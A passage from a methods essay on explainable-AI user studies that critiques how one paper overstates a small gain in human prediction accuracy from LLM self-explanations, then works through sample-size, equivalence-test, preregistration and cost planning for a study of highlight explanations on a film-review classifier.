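Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and present an uncertain gain as an established one. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of yes/no questions, collecting 700 predictions without explanations and 700 with them. People became much more confident with explanations, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions. The abstract nevertheless says that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both people and language models making the same predictions.

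The results table gives no interval for the two-point gain. Because people predicted the same items twice, the uncertainty depends on how many predictions changed between right and wrong. If 10% changed, the 95% interval is about −0.3 to +4.3 points. If 25% changed, it is −1.7 to +5.7, or about −3.5 to +7.5 if each person's answers are modestly correlated (ρ = 0.05). The gain would be significant only if fewer than about 7% of predictions changed and each person's answers were independent. No group repeated the task without explanations, so practice could also account for some of the gain.

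"Consistently" is also a generous description of the results for the seven types of altered question. Accuracy rose by 1 to 6 points for five types, stayed the same for one and fell by 2 points for the other. Elsewhere in the paper, Hong and Roth describe the human gains more accurately as "modest and uneven" and acknowledge that the small sample "limits statistical power for small effects".

The LLM judges improved far more, by about 30 points on average for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one. But they could decline to guess, and declining counted as a wrong answer. In one condition, the weaker judge's overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, but its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%, so most of its improvement came from answering more often. People always had to guess, so their scores could not rise in this way.

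People and the judge gave the same prediction only about 60% of the time, without explanations (0.601) and with them (0.591). On yes/no questions, two predictors who answer at random agree half the time. The judges' large gains are therefore weak evidence of how much the explanations helped people.

### A plan built around 5 points

Suppose researchers want to know whether highlights help people predict a film-review classifier's output. The numbers in this plan are illustrative, and a real study would need figures from its own pilot.

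The first step is to choose the smallest difference of interest, here 5 percentage points. On a 40-item test, that means two more correct predictions per person. If people are normally wrong 30% of the time, this gain would eliminate a sixth of their errors. A smaller gain might still interest researchers who develop explanation methods, but it would probably not justify the extra reading for most users.

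Participants in the study's three arms see no highlights, random highlights or real highlights. Everyone studies the same 40 examples and then takes a test on 40 error-balanced reviews without highlights. The two planned comparisons are real highlights against none and real highlights against random ones. The researchers would also report the difference between random highlights and none as a secondary result.

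A pilot can then show how much scores vary, how long a session takes and whether the test is too easy or too hard. It should not determine the expected effect, because an estimate from a few dozen people could easily be 10 points too high or too low. Even the standard deviation is imprecise. If 30 people's scores have a standard deviation of 10.8 points, the 95% interval for the true value is about 8.6 to 14.5. A cautious researcher would plan for a value above the estimate, such as 12.3, which raises the required sample from 89 to 115 people per arm. Running the pilot with only the no-highlights arm removes the temptation to look at the effect early.

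### How many people the plan needs

Under the assumptions used earlier for a 40-item test, scores have a standard deviation of about 10.8 points and a single comparison needs 73 people per arm. With two comparisons, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.025, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.24 and the required sample to 89 people per arm.

An equivalence test has its own formula, which Lakens gives for the case where the true difference is zero:

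n = 2 (1.645 + 1.28)² (SD / m)²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% threshold for each one-sided test. The 1.28 replaces the usual 0.84 because both tests have to succeed, which splits the 20% risk of failure between them. With a margin of 5 points, one equivalence test needs about 80 people per arm.

| Aim | People per arm |
|---|---|
| Detect a 5-point difference, one comparison | 73 |
| Detect a 5-point difference, two corrected comparisons | 89 |
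| Show equivalence within 5 points if the true difference is 0 | 80 |
| Show equivalence within 5 points if the true difference is 2 | 160 |

The last row shows the risk of planning only for a true difference of exactly zero. If highlights help by 2 points, the difference is still within the margin, but showing this takes twice as many people.

With 89 people per arm, or 267 in total, the standard error of each difference is about 1.6 points. For one comparison, the possible results are:

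| Estimated difference, in either direction | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Less than 2.3 points | Equivalent within 5 points |
| 2.3 to 3.6 points | Undetermined |
| More than 3.6 points | Significant difference |

If highlights have no effect, the study has about an 85% chance of showing equivalence. If they help by 5 points, it has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If they help by 3 points, the three conclusions are about equally likely. Even then, the 95% interval would be about ±3.2 points, compared with ±9.6 for LIME on text in Hase and Bansal's study.

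These calculations apply only to the 40 reviews in the test. If the benefit of highlights varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 10 points, generalizing to other reviews from a single set of 40 would require about 1,800 people per arm at the corrected threshold. With five different sets of 40, each shown to a fifth of the people in every arm, about 110 people per arm would be enough. The five sets need 100 reviews that the classifier got wrong, and a classifier with a 6.5% error rate would have to label about 1,540 reviews to make 100 errors.

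### What to fix before collecting data

Researchers can preregister a study by publishing a dated plan before they collect any data. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for AI evaluations, asks how researchers chose the sample size and the detectable effect, how they handled multiple comparisons, and which hypotheses and analyses they specified in advance. For this study, the plan would include:

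- the measure, which is each person's simulation accuracy on the 40 test items
- the two main comparisons and the threshold of 0.025 for each
- the 5-point margin for equivalence
- the statistical model, including how it handles differences between people and between reviews
- the number of people to recruit and the rule for stopping

The stopping rule matters because repeated testing produces extra false positives. If researchers test halfway through and again at the end, and claim a difference if either p-value is below 0.05, they will claim one about 8% of the time when none exists.

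Publishing the margin in advance prevents researchers from choosing one to fit their results. For example, the psychology paper *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* preregistered a margin of ±0.15 for a correlation and used Lakens's method to calculate the required sample size.

The plan should also include exclusion rules. Failed attention checks are a reasonable ground for exclusion, but low accuracy is not, because the study measures accuracy. A minimum completion time needs more care, since people with less to read finish sooner. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, people who saw only an explanation took 10 minutes on average, while those who also used a chatbot took about 16. Using the same minimum for everyone could therefore exclude more people from one arm than from another and make the arms less comparable. The researchers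 should report how many people they excluded from each arm.

### What it would cost

Reading 80 film reviews and predicting outputs for half of them might take 90 minutes, the length of Arora and colleagues' hotel-review sessions. At the $15 an hour that Hase and Bansal paid, each participant would receive about $23, for a total of roughly $6,000 for 267 people. At the $24.40 an hour that Xuan and colleagues paid in 2026, the total would be about $9,800. The five-set version with 110 people per arm would cost between $7,400 and $12,100. Recruitment fees, the pilot and replacements for excluded participants would add to these amounts.
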